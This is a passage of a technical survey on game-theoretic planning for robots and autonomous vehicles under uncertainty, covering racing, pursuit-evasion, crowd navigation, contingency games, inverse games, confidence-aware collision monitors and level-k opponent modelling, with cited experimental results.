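In the races, each car tried to get further round the track than its rival while keeping a safety margin that grew with its uncertainty. A car could measure more accurately on some parts of the track. If it planned to drive through one of those parts, it could expect to need a smaller margin, and so could overtake in spaces that would otherwise have been too tight. Unlike the lane-changing planner, this one needed no separate reward for gathering information, because reducing uncertainty already helped the car to win.

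A faster car always started behind a slower one. Schwarting and colleagues compared the full planner with two simpler ones.

| Planner in the faster car | Planner in the slower car | Races won by the faster car |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 67% |
| Full | No game theory | 82% |
| No game theory | Full | 64% |
| Full | No uncertainty forecast | 77% |
| No uncertainty forecast | Full | 63% |

The paper's headline result is that the full planner won 44% more races than the planner without game theory. That rival planned with beliefs and forecast its uncertainty, but it assumed that the other car would keep repeating its current action. Averaged over both cars, the full planner won 59% of these races and the rival 41%.

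The second rival used game theory but assumed its uncertainty would stay constant throughout the plan. It still updated its belief after each measurement, but could not plan to become more certain. The full planner won 57% of these races, 33% more than this rival, which collided nearly ten times as often. The full planner was not compared with one that lacked both features.

Schwarting and colleagues report 200 runs. If each comparison used 200 runs, the 57% is about two standard errors above an even split and the 59% is about two and a half.

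The full planner's advantage came mostly from defending a lead. In the faster car, it beat another full planner only 3 or 4 percentage points more often than the simpler planners did. In the slower car, it held off a faster full planner 33% of the time, compared with 18% and 23% for the simpler ones.

### One belief for everyone

The planner avoids nested beliefs by assuming that a robot's belief about its neighbour matches the neighbour's belief about itself, so all agents share one belief. This assumption was false in the races, because each car had its own measurements, but the full planner still won more often. However, the cars had similar information and differed mainly in their measurement errors.

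Assuming a shared belief causes a more serious problem at the doorway. The robot knows its own position, so the planner assumes the nurse knows it too. The planner can represent a nurse who is unsure exactly where the robot is, but only if the robot is equally unsure. It cannot represent a nurse who has not noticed the robot at all.

In *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation*, Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) call this kind of assumption self-projecting. Their robots still use it to predict one another while moving, but the method for computing the policies accounts for differences between the robots' private estimates. This reduced the average cost by up to 40% compared with policies that ignored uncertainty. The robots share their policies and sensor models before they start, which is feasible within a fleet but not between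 a robot and a nurse.

A Gaussian distribution also has only one peak. If a pursuer is equally likely to be 5 metres to the east or 5 metres to the west, the matching Gaussian is centred midway between the two positions, where the pursuer never is. The same problem arises when the robot does not know whether a neighbour has seen it.

### Looking before running away

In the main example of *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the pursuer is in either the east or the west. The evader starts between the two locations and has a camera that faces the way it is moving. A passive planner, which does not consider what it might see later, flees from the pursuer's average location. An active planner briefly turns to check one side before choosing its escape route, because if it sees nothing there, the pursuer must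 be on the other side.

To plan this way, each player needs a policy that maps its recent observations to actions. The planner stores possible situations as particles, which can represent two separate locations. Each particle contains the positions of all the players and what each has observed, so one particle might describe a pursuer in the east and an evader that has looked only west. At every time step, the planner does the following:

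1. Simulate the next few steps from a sample of the particles.
2. Adjust each player's policy slightly to lower its expected cost, given the others' current policies, and repeat.
3. Apply the robot's policy to its real observations and take one action.
4. Move all the particles forward, with new simulated observations for every player, and plan again.

The planner uses the robot's real observations to correct only a small proportion of the particles, because the opponent does not know what the robot has seen and must prepare for everything the robot might have seen. If the robot kept only the particles that fit its own observations, it would be planning against an opponent that knew those observations too.

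Krusniak and colleagues tested the planner in simulated games of tag between two drones. The table gives the average distance score over 20 games for each pairing. Lower scores favour the pursuer.

| | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive evader | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Active evader | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Active planning helped both players, although the standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.9. The result was clearer in a warehouse task, where a robot had to choose between two jobs while avoiding an older robot that ignored it. The robot received more accurate position reports near a central station. The active planner went to the station first, then chose the job further from the other robot. Its average cost over 70 trials fell from −0.02 to −1.76, a difference of almost three standard errors.

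Active planning made the evader do worse in hide-and-seek, which added obstacles that blocked the view. In their full paper, the researchers suggest that six past observations were too few for a good hiding strategy. In the shorter conference version, they suggest instead that the evader had little reason to gather information.

These comparisons assumed that both players had found the same equilibrium, but players who plan separately can find different ones. In one game, the pursuer expected the evader to turn right at the boundary, but the evader planned to turn left. Solving the game several times and assigning different solutions to different particles improved both players' results, because the pursuer could then drop the particles that had predicted the wrong turn. Schwarting and colleagues' planner also finds only a solution near its starting guess, so it may have the same problem.

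The added detail makes planning slow. In tag, one adjustment took about 0.085 seconds per player, so the 100 adjustments in each plan took about 17 seconds for both players. The method also requires a smooth sensor model. A player outside the camera's view is still visible, with an error that grows with the angle, whereas a nurse facing away from someone cannot see them.

### Assuming that it has been seen

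A robot that wrongly assumes its neighbour has noticed it will expect the neighbour to make room. Suppose a neighbour waits if it has noticed the robot and goes if it has not. By the threshold from the first doorway example, the robot should go only if it is at least 73% sure that the neighbour has noticed it. If half of all neighbours are looking at their phones, a robot that assumes everyone has noticed it expects to earn 4 by going but earns −3 on average, while waiting would earn 0.5.

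The same mistake leads the robot to misinterpret what it observes. Suppose 20% of neighbours have an urgent delivery and go even when they see the robot, and half of all neighbours have not seen it. Of the neighbours who go, only 33% are urgent, and the other 67% are ordinary neighbours who would have stopped if the robot had beeped. A robot that assumes it is visible will wrongly conclude that all of them are urgent.

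*In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that infers a person's field of view from their actions. The robot considers several viewing angles and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that best explain what the person does. This relaxes the assumption of a known sensor model, but the robot still needs a model of how the person would act with each field of view. The method also assumes that the viewing angle stays fixed during an interaction, although attention can change from moment to moment.

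### Moving into view

If the robot can make itself noticed, it may not have to wait. In the example with the phones, the expected payoff of going rises to 2.6 if the robot first moves to where 90% of neighbours would notice it. Waiting in its original position has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the move is worthwhile if making it reduces the payoff by less than 2.1.

Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, built a kitchen robot that makes such detours. It assumes that its partner has a 120-degree field of view and must see something for three time steps to notice it. It also tracks what the partner last saw. In one case, the robot walked beside its partner for three steps to show that it was carrying an onion. A robot that assumed its partner saw everything put the onion on the chopping board without the partner noticing.

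In simulations of six kitchens, the detours reduced the average number of actions from 165 to 152. In a study with 27 people, the robot reduced interruptions and mistaken beliefs in one kitchen but made no significant difference in another, where people could easily see most of the room. Participants sometimes found the robot's movements confusing.

In a cooking game that Fu and colleagues tested with 12 people, participants completed an average of 3.2 subtasks with the original robot, which assumed that they saw everything, 5.7 with a version that tried to stay out of view, and 11.8 with a version that tried to stay in view. Since even the version that stayed out of view did better than the original, some of the improvement may have come from changing a poor original policy. The game also let participants look for an item only after they had seen the robot carrying it, which made visibility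 especially valuable.

In a driving game, participants had 14 collisions in total when the surrounding cars tried to stay out of view, compared with 15 in ordinary traffic and 17 when the cars tried to stay in view. These differences are too small to establish an effect, but simulations with one of the two traffic models showed a larger drop, from 4.0 collisions per session to 2.6. The cars often left the driver's view by speeding up, which also cleared the road ahead, so the benefit may not have come from their being out of view.

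## A pedestrian in the robot's path: unknown intentions and wrong models

A robot crossing a hospital lobby at visiting time has to plan around many people at once. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner's predictions can lead it to classify every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem. People can cross the same lobby because they make room for one another.

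### Why perfect predictions don't prevent freezing

Uncertainty explains part of the problem. A simple tracker assumes that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, with some random variation, so the area where that person might be grows with every step of the forecast. After a few seconds, the areas for a handful of people can cover the whole room. Many researchers therefore tried to shrink these areas with better models of how individuals move.

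Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even knowing exactly which path each person will take can't solve the problem in a dense crowd. The robot still has to fit its own path between theirs, and each additional person takes up more of the floor. The best remaining path gets worse as the number of people grows, and uncertainty can only make it worse.

Two people might walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, with a gap of 0.5 metres between them and 0.45 metres on either side. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, so it can't fit through any of the gaps, although the free width adds up to 1.4 metres. If one person moved 0.15 metres towards the wall, the robot could pass between them. Even an accurate forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there would leave out that sidestep.

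The same thing happens at the doorway if several people approach. Suppose each has a 10% chance of going, whatever the robot does. With two people, the chance that at least one goes is 19%, and the robot should go. With three, it is 27%, just above the 4/15 threshold, and the robot should wait. But if seeing the robot move makes people stop nine times out of ten when they would otherwise have gone, each has only a 1% chance of going. The robot could then go in front of as many as 30 people.

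Recent work on pedestrians supports the idea that people plan around one another's plans. *Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics* (Raulin-Foissac and Nicolas, 2026) models walkers who respond to where they expect others to be, and these expectations can depend on the walkers' own next moves. The model reproduced how people cross cluttered spaces and get off a crowded train, which had been difficult with earlier models.

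### Treating the robot as a member of the crowd

Trautman considered predicting how the crowd would respond to each path the robot might take, but rejected this because if the robot's model had everyone giving way, the robot would be aggressive and possibly dangerous. That objection applies only to models in which people always yield. The lane-changing planners also predicted how other drivers would respond to the car's movements, but allowed for drivers who would not make room.

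Trautman's own solution predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with a separate forecast for each person, using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole paths. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every time step:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the agents are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations in which people and the robot all shift slightly can therefore be more probable than those in which everyone walks straight.

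The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation. If somebody fails to make room, the new observations eventually outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them. However, at the doorway, the method makes a collision improbable but gives no basis for choosing whether the robot or the neighbour goes first.

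### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this approach on lunchtime crowds in a Caltech cafeteria. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through people who had not been told how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

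Three of the planners differed in whether they modelled cooperation and whether they considered several possible destinations for each person, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The noncooperative planner ran in denser crowds than the other two, with 46% of its runs in the four densest groups the researchers reported, compared with 27% and 19%. The last column of the table therefore reweights the results to the crowd densities that the noncooperative planner faced.

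| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs at matching densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several destinations, no cooperation | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| One destination, cooperation | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Several destinations, cooperation | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the full cooperative planner. At matching densities, the ratio is about two. This adjustment is rough because the full planner had only five runs in the two densest groups, all of them unsafe. Even so, cooperation makes a substantial difference.

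The noncooperative planner rarely found a way through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where small movement errors could cause a collision. A simpler planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever its path was unsafe. It had no unsafe runs, but it could not make progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. The full cooperative planner was nearly as fast as human operators at most densities, but the operators never had an unsafe run.

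People can make room only for a robot they notice. The original robot was almost invisible to diners above 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Signs also warned of a robot, and the operator walked within a few metres of it. People may have cooperated partly in response to the operator, although this applied to every planner.

Avoiding places where the robot might freeze can also help. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot would get stuck among pedestrians or get in their way, and steers it around that zone. In difficult simulated and indoor tests, this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. The robot also limits how sharply it turns so that it doesn't lose sight of nearby obstacles. However, a crowd that fills the room may leave no free space for a detour.

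A crowd can also make a robot lose track of its own position. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that pedestrians may block every landmark the robot uses to locate itself. The robot has to account for this risk when choosing where to drive and where to point its camera.

### One plan with several endings

A single pedestrian can also block every path if the robot can't predict where they are going. Suppose someone in the middle of the road is walking to the right but has just looked back to the left. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for an approaching car to respond. It can assume the most likely intention, brake until the intention is clear, or slow down a little and plan a different continuation for each intention.

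Suppose, with the doorway payoffs, that the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour intends to wait and a 40% chance that it intends to go. If the robot plans only for the likelier intention, it goes, with an expected payoff of −1.6. If it considers both intentions but assumes that it will learn nothing more, its best choice is to wait, with an expected payoff of 0.4. If it can approach safely for another second and the neighbour's intention becomes clear in that time, it can go when the neighbour intends to wait and wait when the neighbour intends to go, which raises the expected payoff to 2.8.

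A contingency game extends this idea to continuous motion. The robot chooses one plan for each possible intention θ so as to minimise

Σ_θ b(θ) · J(robot's plan for θ, pedestrian's plan for θ)

where b(θ) is its belief in that intention and J is its cost. All the robot's plans must be identical until the branching time, t_b, when the planner assumes that the intention will become clear. For each θ, a separate version of the pedestrian minimises its own cost, given the robot's plan for that θ. Peters and colleagues solve for all these plans together as a Nash equilibrium, with limits on how close the two can come, using existing software.

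The branching time t_b determines how cautious the shared first stretch is. If t_b is the first step, the plans share no steps and the robot has to pick one, usually the plan for the likeliest intention. If t_b is the last step, a single plan must be safe for every intention. In the pedestrian example, the car then treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard. With a branching time in between, the car slows less because it should have more information about the pedestrian's intention before it has to choose a side.

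To estimate t_b, the planner simulates the pedestrian following the predicted path for each intention exactly, and finds the step at which its belief would assign that intention a probability of about 96%. The estimate is the latest of these steps. For example, if the pedestrian would walk at 1 metre per second towards either side, the two predicted positions move 0.4 metres further apart every 0.2 seconds. Starting from equal probabilities, the robot would need three observations if people typically stray half a metre from their predicted positions, and five if they stray a metre.

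This estimate is optimistic, because a real pedestrian may hesitate or turn back. In the doorway example, if the neighbour's approach reveals its intention correctly only 80% of the time, the plan is worth 1.4 instead of 2.8. The planner also treats the branching time as fixed when it chooses a plan so, unlike the dual-control planner for cars, it does not choose movements to reveal the intention sooner.

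### Tests of contingency games

Peters and colleagues simulated the car and the pedestrian from 70 starting positions, with five levels of randomness in how closely the pedestrian's movements matched the predictions. They also simulated a car overtaking another that might change lanes. In both scenarios, planning for only the most likely intention and a simpler method that assumed constant velocity each failed significantly more often than the contingency game. The contingency game failed in fewer than 1% of runs.

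A planner that assumed its uncertainty would never fall was as safe as the contingency game, but it braked more and had higher costs. The contingency game's advantage depended on estimating the branching time, t_b, and disappeared when t_b was fixed at the next step. The game's costs were lower with the true branching time than with the estimate, but no real robot could know the true time in advance.

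The simulated pedestrians followed solutions of the same kind of game that the planner solved. They knew their own intentions and responded rationally to the car, and the car's list of possible intentions always included the right one. Computation is another limitation, because there is a separate case for every combination of the pedestrians' intentions. Five pedestrians with two possible destinations each produce 32 cases, and the solving time generally grows with the cube of the size of the plans.

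### Learning what the intentions might be

A contingency game needs a list of intentions and a probability for each. An inverse game infers them by finding which goals would make the observed movements an equilibrium. The usual method returns the single goal that best fits the movements, which is unreliable if several goals fit equally well. For example, a driver approaching an intersection may move in the same way whether they will turn left or go straight.

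Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, infer a probability distribution over goals instead. They train a neural network on recorded interactions without labels for anyone's intentions. One part of the network turns the observed movements into a possible goal. A game solver then calculates how both agents would move if that were the goal, and training adjusts the network until the calculated paths match the recorded ones. Because the solver treats the network's output as a goal when it calculates the paths, the network learns to represent goals.

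Training the network takes about 14 hours, but the robot can then draw 1,000 possible goals in 7 milliseconds without solving any games. If the observed movements reveal little about the goal, the samples stay spread out. For instance, when one car is stuck behind another on a single-lane road, the samples cover a wide range of speeds that the driver behind might prefer.

In 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, another car either turned left across the robot car's path or went straight. The table covers the left turns and compares four ways of using the information. The researchers counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot car knew the other car's goal.

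| What the robot car planned for | Collisions when the other car arrived first | Collisions when the robot car arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution of goals | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| The most probable goal in that distribution | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| The goal that best fits the movements | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| A random goal, ignoring the movements | 17.8% | 7.6% |

The first planner grouped the sampled goals into two clusters and then used the method from contingency games. Most of the improvement came from the inference, because even planning for the single most probable goal reduced collisions from about 17% to 0.8% in the more dangerous case. Planning for the best-fitting goal was hardly better than planning for a random one, because it ignored how often drivers turn left. Jain and colleagues trained and tested their network on the same mix of left turns and straight drives, so it had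 good information about how often each occurred, but a robot trained in one hospital might not have such good information in another.

### Adding images

A newly arrived agent has no history of movement, but it may already be visible, so Jain and colleagues added a camera image to the observations. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour worked like a turn signal. In another, trucks could only go straight, while cars were equally likely to turn left or go straight.

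In the colour test, the collision rate with left-turning cars that arrived first fell from 1.6% without images to 0.0% with them. In the truck test, the collision rate with left-turning cars fell from 1.7% to 0.6%. Each difference is about two runs. The images had a clearer effect on comfort. When the other vehicle was a truck, the robot car recognised early that the truck would go straight, so the robot car steered less.

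The same approach could let a hospital robot learn that people pushing beds usually turn towards the lifts. But a visual cue is only as reliable as its link with behaviour in the training data. A robot that had learned the colour rule would make a confident but wrong prediction about a blue car that went straight. The car's movements would eventually contradict that prediction, but by then the robot might have less room to respond. The tests used simulated vehicles, so they don't show which cues would work for pedestrians.

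### A person whom no hypothesis fits

One diner in the cafeteria noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving with it to stay in front. The robot could not have predicted this from any list of destinations. A more ordinary case is a nurse who steps around a spill that the robot can't see. Her movement makes sense, but it doesn't fit any goal the robot has considered.

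Bayes' rule can make the robot more confident in this situation, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the nurse heading for the lift and for the stairs. She then steps to a point 1 metre from where the lift hypothesis predicted and 2 metres from where the stairs hypothesis predicted. If the robot's model assumes typical errors of half a metre, this one observation raises the probability that she is going to the lift to 99.8%, although both predictions were poor.

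As a remedy, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 interpreting the rationality parameter β as confidence in the model. When someone takes actions to which the model gave low probability, the estimate of β falls and the softmax rule spreads its predictions over more actions. The robot can make this adjustment without any information about the spill, because it only has to detect that its predictions have been poor.

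Suppose the robot at the doorway assumes that its neighbour is a level-1 agent, and gives a 90% probability to β = 1 and 10% to β = 0. It predicts an 8% chance that the neighbour will go, so it should go itself. If it then sees the neighbour go in a similar situation, the probability that β = 0 rises to 65%, and the predicted chance that the neighbour will go next time rises to 34%. The robot should now wait. A robot that had fixed β at 1 would still predict a 3% chance and drive into the doorway.

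### A safety monitor that adjusts its caution

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to adjust a safety monitor, which runs alongside the planner and takes control only when a collision would otherwise become unavoidable. The monitor identifies these moments by calculating the set of situations in which the robot could not avoid a collision if the other agent made the worst possible moves.

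The size of this unsafe set depends on which moves the monitor allows for. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. If a person might walk towards it at 2 metres per second, the robot must start braking when they are 1.25 metres apart to stop before they meet. If the monitor can rule out anything faster than 0.5 metres per second, the robot can wait until they are half a metre apart.

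Tian and colleagues use a model of the other driver to rule out unlikely moves. The driver is either a leader, who expects the robot to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to the robot. The monitor works as follows:

1. Observe the last two seconds of driving and update a joint belief about the driver's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.
2. Use this belief to calculate the probability of each path the driver might take over the next two seconds.
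3. Discard paths with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. Find the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining paths, and look up the unsafe set for those limits.
5. Let the planner drive unless the car reaches the edge of that set.

If the driver behaves like neither a leader nor a follower, the belief shifts towards β = 0.1. All the paths then have similar probabilities, so the monitor discards few of them and the unsafe set grows towards the worst case. The cutoff has to suit the number of candidate paths, because with more than 1,000 equally likely paths, each would have a probability below 0.001 and the monitor would discard them all.

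### What caution and confidence cost

Tian and colleagues simulated a roundabout and a highway lane change, with 20 interactions for each kind of driver. The table shows how often the monitor took control, as a percentage.

| Other driver | Roundabout: worst-case monitor | Roundabout: adaptive monitor | Highway: worst-case monitor | Highway: adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
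| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With drivers who followed the model, the adaptive monitor intervened far less than the worst-case monitor, and the robot's reward was 28% higher at the roundabout and 24% higher on the highway. With drivers who ignored the robot, the adaptive monitor was almost as cautious as the worst-case one. No collisions occurred with either monitor, but 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%.

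Two further tests at the roundabout examined parts of the method separately. A version that inferred the driver's role but always treated its model as reliable collided in 25% of its encounters with drivers who ignored the robot. Another version tracked its confidence but, like the 2018 method, used a model in which people don't react to the robot. It had no collisions, but it intervened at a rate of 24.7 even when the driver was willing to cooperate, about as often as the worst-case monitor. Its model couldn't account for the driver slowing down, so its confidence in any prediction was low.

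At the doorway, the robot receives a penalty of 4 for waiting needlessly and 11 for going at the wrong time. Suppose its model predicts that the neighbour will wait. If the robot assumes that a neighbour outside the model acts at random, it should go when it is at least 47% sure that the model applies. If it assumes that such a neighbour always goes, it needs to be 73% sure. The worst-case assumption is safer, but it makes the robot wait in many situations where going would be better on average.

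Confidence also takes time to fall. The nurse may walk exactly as predicted for several seconds, so the monitor shrinks its unsafe set and lets the robot come within half a metre. If she then steps quickly towards the robot to avoid the spill, the robot no longer has the 1.25 metres it would need. In the simulations, the drivers who ignored the robot held their speed and steering constant, so this experiment didn't test a sudden change.

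In a crowd, planning for the worst case as a fallback can cause the freezing problem again. If each person has a 5% chance of doing something the model doesn't explain, the chance that at least one of 20 people does so is 64%. A robot that then prepares for any movement by that person may have no safe path, especially if the person is nearby. The fallback works best when the robot has space to retreat or can stop without blocking anyone.

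Tian and colleagues also applied the monitors to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but people still drove in ways it would have prevented. Even a monitor given the actual limits of the other driver's next movements was more cautious than real drivers. Because the recorded cars could not react to an intervention, this comparison measures caution but doesn't show whether the adaptive monitor would have prevented accidents.

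### When better prediction improves navigation

As with the firefighting crews, a more accurate prediction helps only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot at the doorway estimates a 30% chance that the neighbour will go. Lowering that estimate to 20% changes the robot's action, but lowering it further to 10% does not. Both changes could improve a standard accuracy score by the same amount.

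In the cafeteria runs, which took place in real crowds, considering several destinations reduced unsafe runs from 42% to 32% at matching densities among the planners that modelled cooperation, but the robot didn't reach its goal any faster. Trautman and colleagues concluded that modelling cooperation matters more than improving predictions of individuals. Their results support this for dense crowds. However, they didn't test a noncooperative planner with simpler predictions, so the results don't show how much improving individual predictions helps a planner that doesn't model cooperation.

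Prediction had a larger effect at the simulated intersection, where the robot car had to decide, before the other car revealed its goal, whether to yield. A better estimate of the goal changed that decision. When the other car was going straight and didn't get in the way, a better estimate mainly let the robot car steer somewhat less.

Tests on recorded crowds can miss the most important part of a prediction, which is how people will make room for the robot, because the people in the recording can't react to it. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, suggest using simulations to rule planners out, since a good simulation result doesn't prove that a planner will work among people. In their comparison, a widely used reactive planner froze and had too many collisions. Of two planners trained by reinforcement learning, one froze and the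 other kept moving but collided too often to justify use in a real crowd.

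## An evader of unknown reasoning depth: why identifying the opponent is not enough

A robot that is unsure what kind of neighbour it faces can do badly by responding only to the most likely kind. In the contingency-game example at the doorway, this rule picks the wrong action whenever the chance that the neighbour goes is between 4/15 and one half. If that chance is 45%, the robot expects the neighbour to wait, so it goes. It is right about the neighbour 55% of the time but loses 2.3 per meeting on average. Waiting would gain it 0.45 on average, even though the neighbour goes only 45% of the time.

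Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, prove a related result by constructing a case in which the model that better predicts an opponent's past behaviour leads to worse decisions after that behaviour changes. This can happen because an agent's actions affect what it observes, so two kinds of opponent may look identical under its current actions but require different responses later. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

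### Playing one level higher

A common rule in pursuit-evasion games is to estimate the opponent's reasoning level and play one level higher. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule on an 18 × 18 grid where an evader tries to reach one of two exits and wind blows both players off course. Each player assumes its opponent reasons at the level that makes the opponent's recent moves most probable, then plays the response to that level.

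Choosing the wrong level made little difference in this game. Over 1,500 simulated games against a level-2 evader, a level-3 pursuer won 51.7%, while pursuers at the other levels from 1 to 6 won between 47.6% and 51.2%. The higher levels behaved almost identically, so they were hard to tell apart, but confusing them did little harm.

Mistakes do more harm when the responses are more specialised. Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, trained one pair of drones to catch a level-0 evader and another to catch a level-1 evader. The table shows how often each pair won.

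| Pursuers trained against | Level-0 evader | Level-1 evader |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 80% | 3% |
| Level 1 | 10% | 60% |

The researchers then added a classifier, a neural network that estimated the evader's level during the chase so that the pursuers could switch to the matching policy. Win rates rose from 3% to 28% and from 10% to 18% for pursuers that started with the wrong policy, but fell from 60% to 45% for pursuers that started with the right policy against the level-1 evader. The classifier had been 98% accurate in training, but it was slow to identify the right level in these chases. The researchers attributed this to its training data, in which the pursuers never changed policy during a chase.

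### Nine responses and three selectors

Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, extended the problem to nine evader levels. Two drones chase an evader across a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles that block movement, sight or both. One drone flies above the buildings and has a wide view of the ground. The other flies at the evader's height and has a narrower view, but it can see some places hidden from above. Only this lower drone can make the capture. The drones share what they see, but they don't know where the evader started or where it is going.

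The prey in the 1995 pursuit study moved at random, but most of these evaders have learned to escape. The level-0 evader mixes the shortest route to its destination with random moves. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train pursuers and evaders at successive levels, each against an opponent one level below. This produced evaders at levels 0 to 8 and nine pursuer policies, one trained to respond to each evader.

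At every step of a chase, a selector uses the drones' observations so far to choose which of the nine responses will supply the next move. Kalanther and colleagues compared three selectors:

- **A classifier trained offline.** It learned to estimate the evader's level from recorded chases in which the pursuers used one response throughout. The drones then use the response paired with the likeliest level.
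- **A classifier trained on its own choices.** The researchers let this classifier direct the drones, labelled the resulting observations with the evader's true level, retrained it on them and repeated the process. It also selects the response paired with the likeliest level.
- **A selector trained on reward.** It learned by reinforcement learning which response to choose, with a reward only for capturing the evader. It never has to estimate the level.

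The reward-trained selector earned 19.8% more than the offline classifier and 11.2% more than the classifier trained on its own choices, so training on its own choices closed about 40% of the gap. The classifier trained this way generally became more accurate as a chase went on, whereas the offline classifier became less accurate after about five steps. The offline classifier also had less training data, about 3.6 million steps compared with 40 million, but more recordings of the same kind would still have contained no switches.

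These percentages reflect how quickly evaders are caught as well as how many. Each reward shrinks by 1% for every step the chase lasts, so catching the same evaders about eleven steps sooner would also increase earnings by 11.2%.

Kalanther and colleagues also trained a policy that controlled the drones' movements directly, without using the stored responses. The reward-trained selector did about as well with 60% fewer training steps. This saved at most 24 million steps, while training the stored pursuers and evaders took 340 million. The researchers consider the comparison fair because the direct policy trained against the same evaders, and creating those evaders also required training pursuers. But a team that already had a good simulation of its opponents would not need to create evaders this way, so it would have to include the steps spent training the stored responses in the comparison.

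### Why the paired response can fail

Kalanther and colleagues give two reasons why a selector should not always choose the response paired with the most likely level. Some mistakes have worse consequences than others, as at the doorway, and a response may perform poorly in situations that were not in its training.

The win rates from 2025 show how much it might matter that some misidentifications do more harm than others. With only those two evaders, the pursuers should use the response to level 0 whenever they think the probability of level 0 is above 45%. Responding to the likelier level is therefore a mistake only when that probability is between 45% and 50%. With nine levels, the likeliest might have a probability of only 20%, and a response that does fairly well against several of the others could be much better than the response to the likeliest.

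*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a way to account for these losses without training a new selector. The agent records how well each stored policy performed on each known type of task. It then estimates how likely it is to be facing each type and combines those estimates with the record to choose which policy to try next. A robot at the doorway that maximised expected performance in this way would wait. The 2026 pursuit study did not test this method, so it doesn't show how much of the 11.2% gap the method could close.

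Unfamiliar situations are a separate problem. A policy trained to catch a level-0 evader learns from the positions that arise when it directs the whole chase. If other policies direct the drones for the first twenty steps, the drones may reach positions that this policy never encountered in training, and it may choose poor moves there even if the evader really is at level 0. An exact best response can have the same problem, because it only has to be optimal in situations that can arise when it is used from the start.

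The researchers tested this with a delayed oracle. The drones followed a classifier's choices for a set number of steps. The oracle then revealed the evader's true level, and the drones used the response paired with that level for the rest of the chase. The later the reveal, the less reward the drones earned. With a long enough delay, they earned less than with the reward-trained selector, even though the oracle had correctly identified the evader.

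Part of this result follows from the test's design. A chase lasts at most 100 steps, so with a delay of 100 the drones follow the classifier throughout, and the classifiers had already received less reward than the reward-trained selector. A late reveal also leaves the drones wherever the classifier has taken them. The rapid fall in reward as the delay grows is better evidence that the paired responses perform poorly partway through a chase. A more direct test would start the paired response and the reward-trained selector from the same positions.

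The reward-trained selector used the response paired with the true level only some of the time. Late in a chase, it did so about as often as a random choice would, or less. Yet the choice of response mattered, because when the drones used one response throughout, the paired response's win rate was on average 32% better than the alternatives'. We can't tell from the selector's choices which problem it was avoiding, because it may have been hedging between several possible levels. Retraining the responses from positions partway through a chase would help to separate the two problems, since those positions would become familiar but some mistakes would still do more harm than others.

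### Calculating a new action

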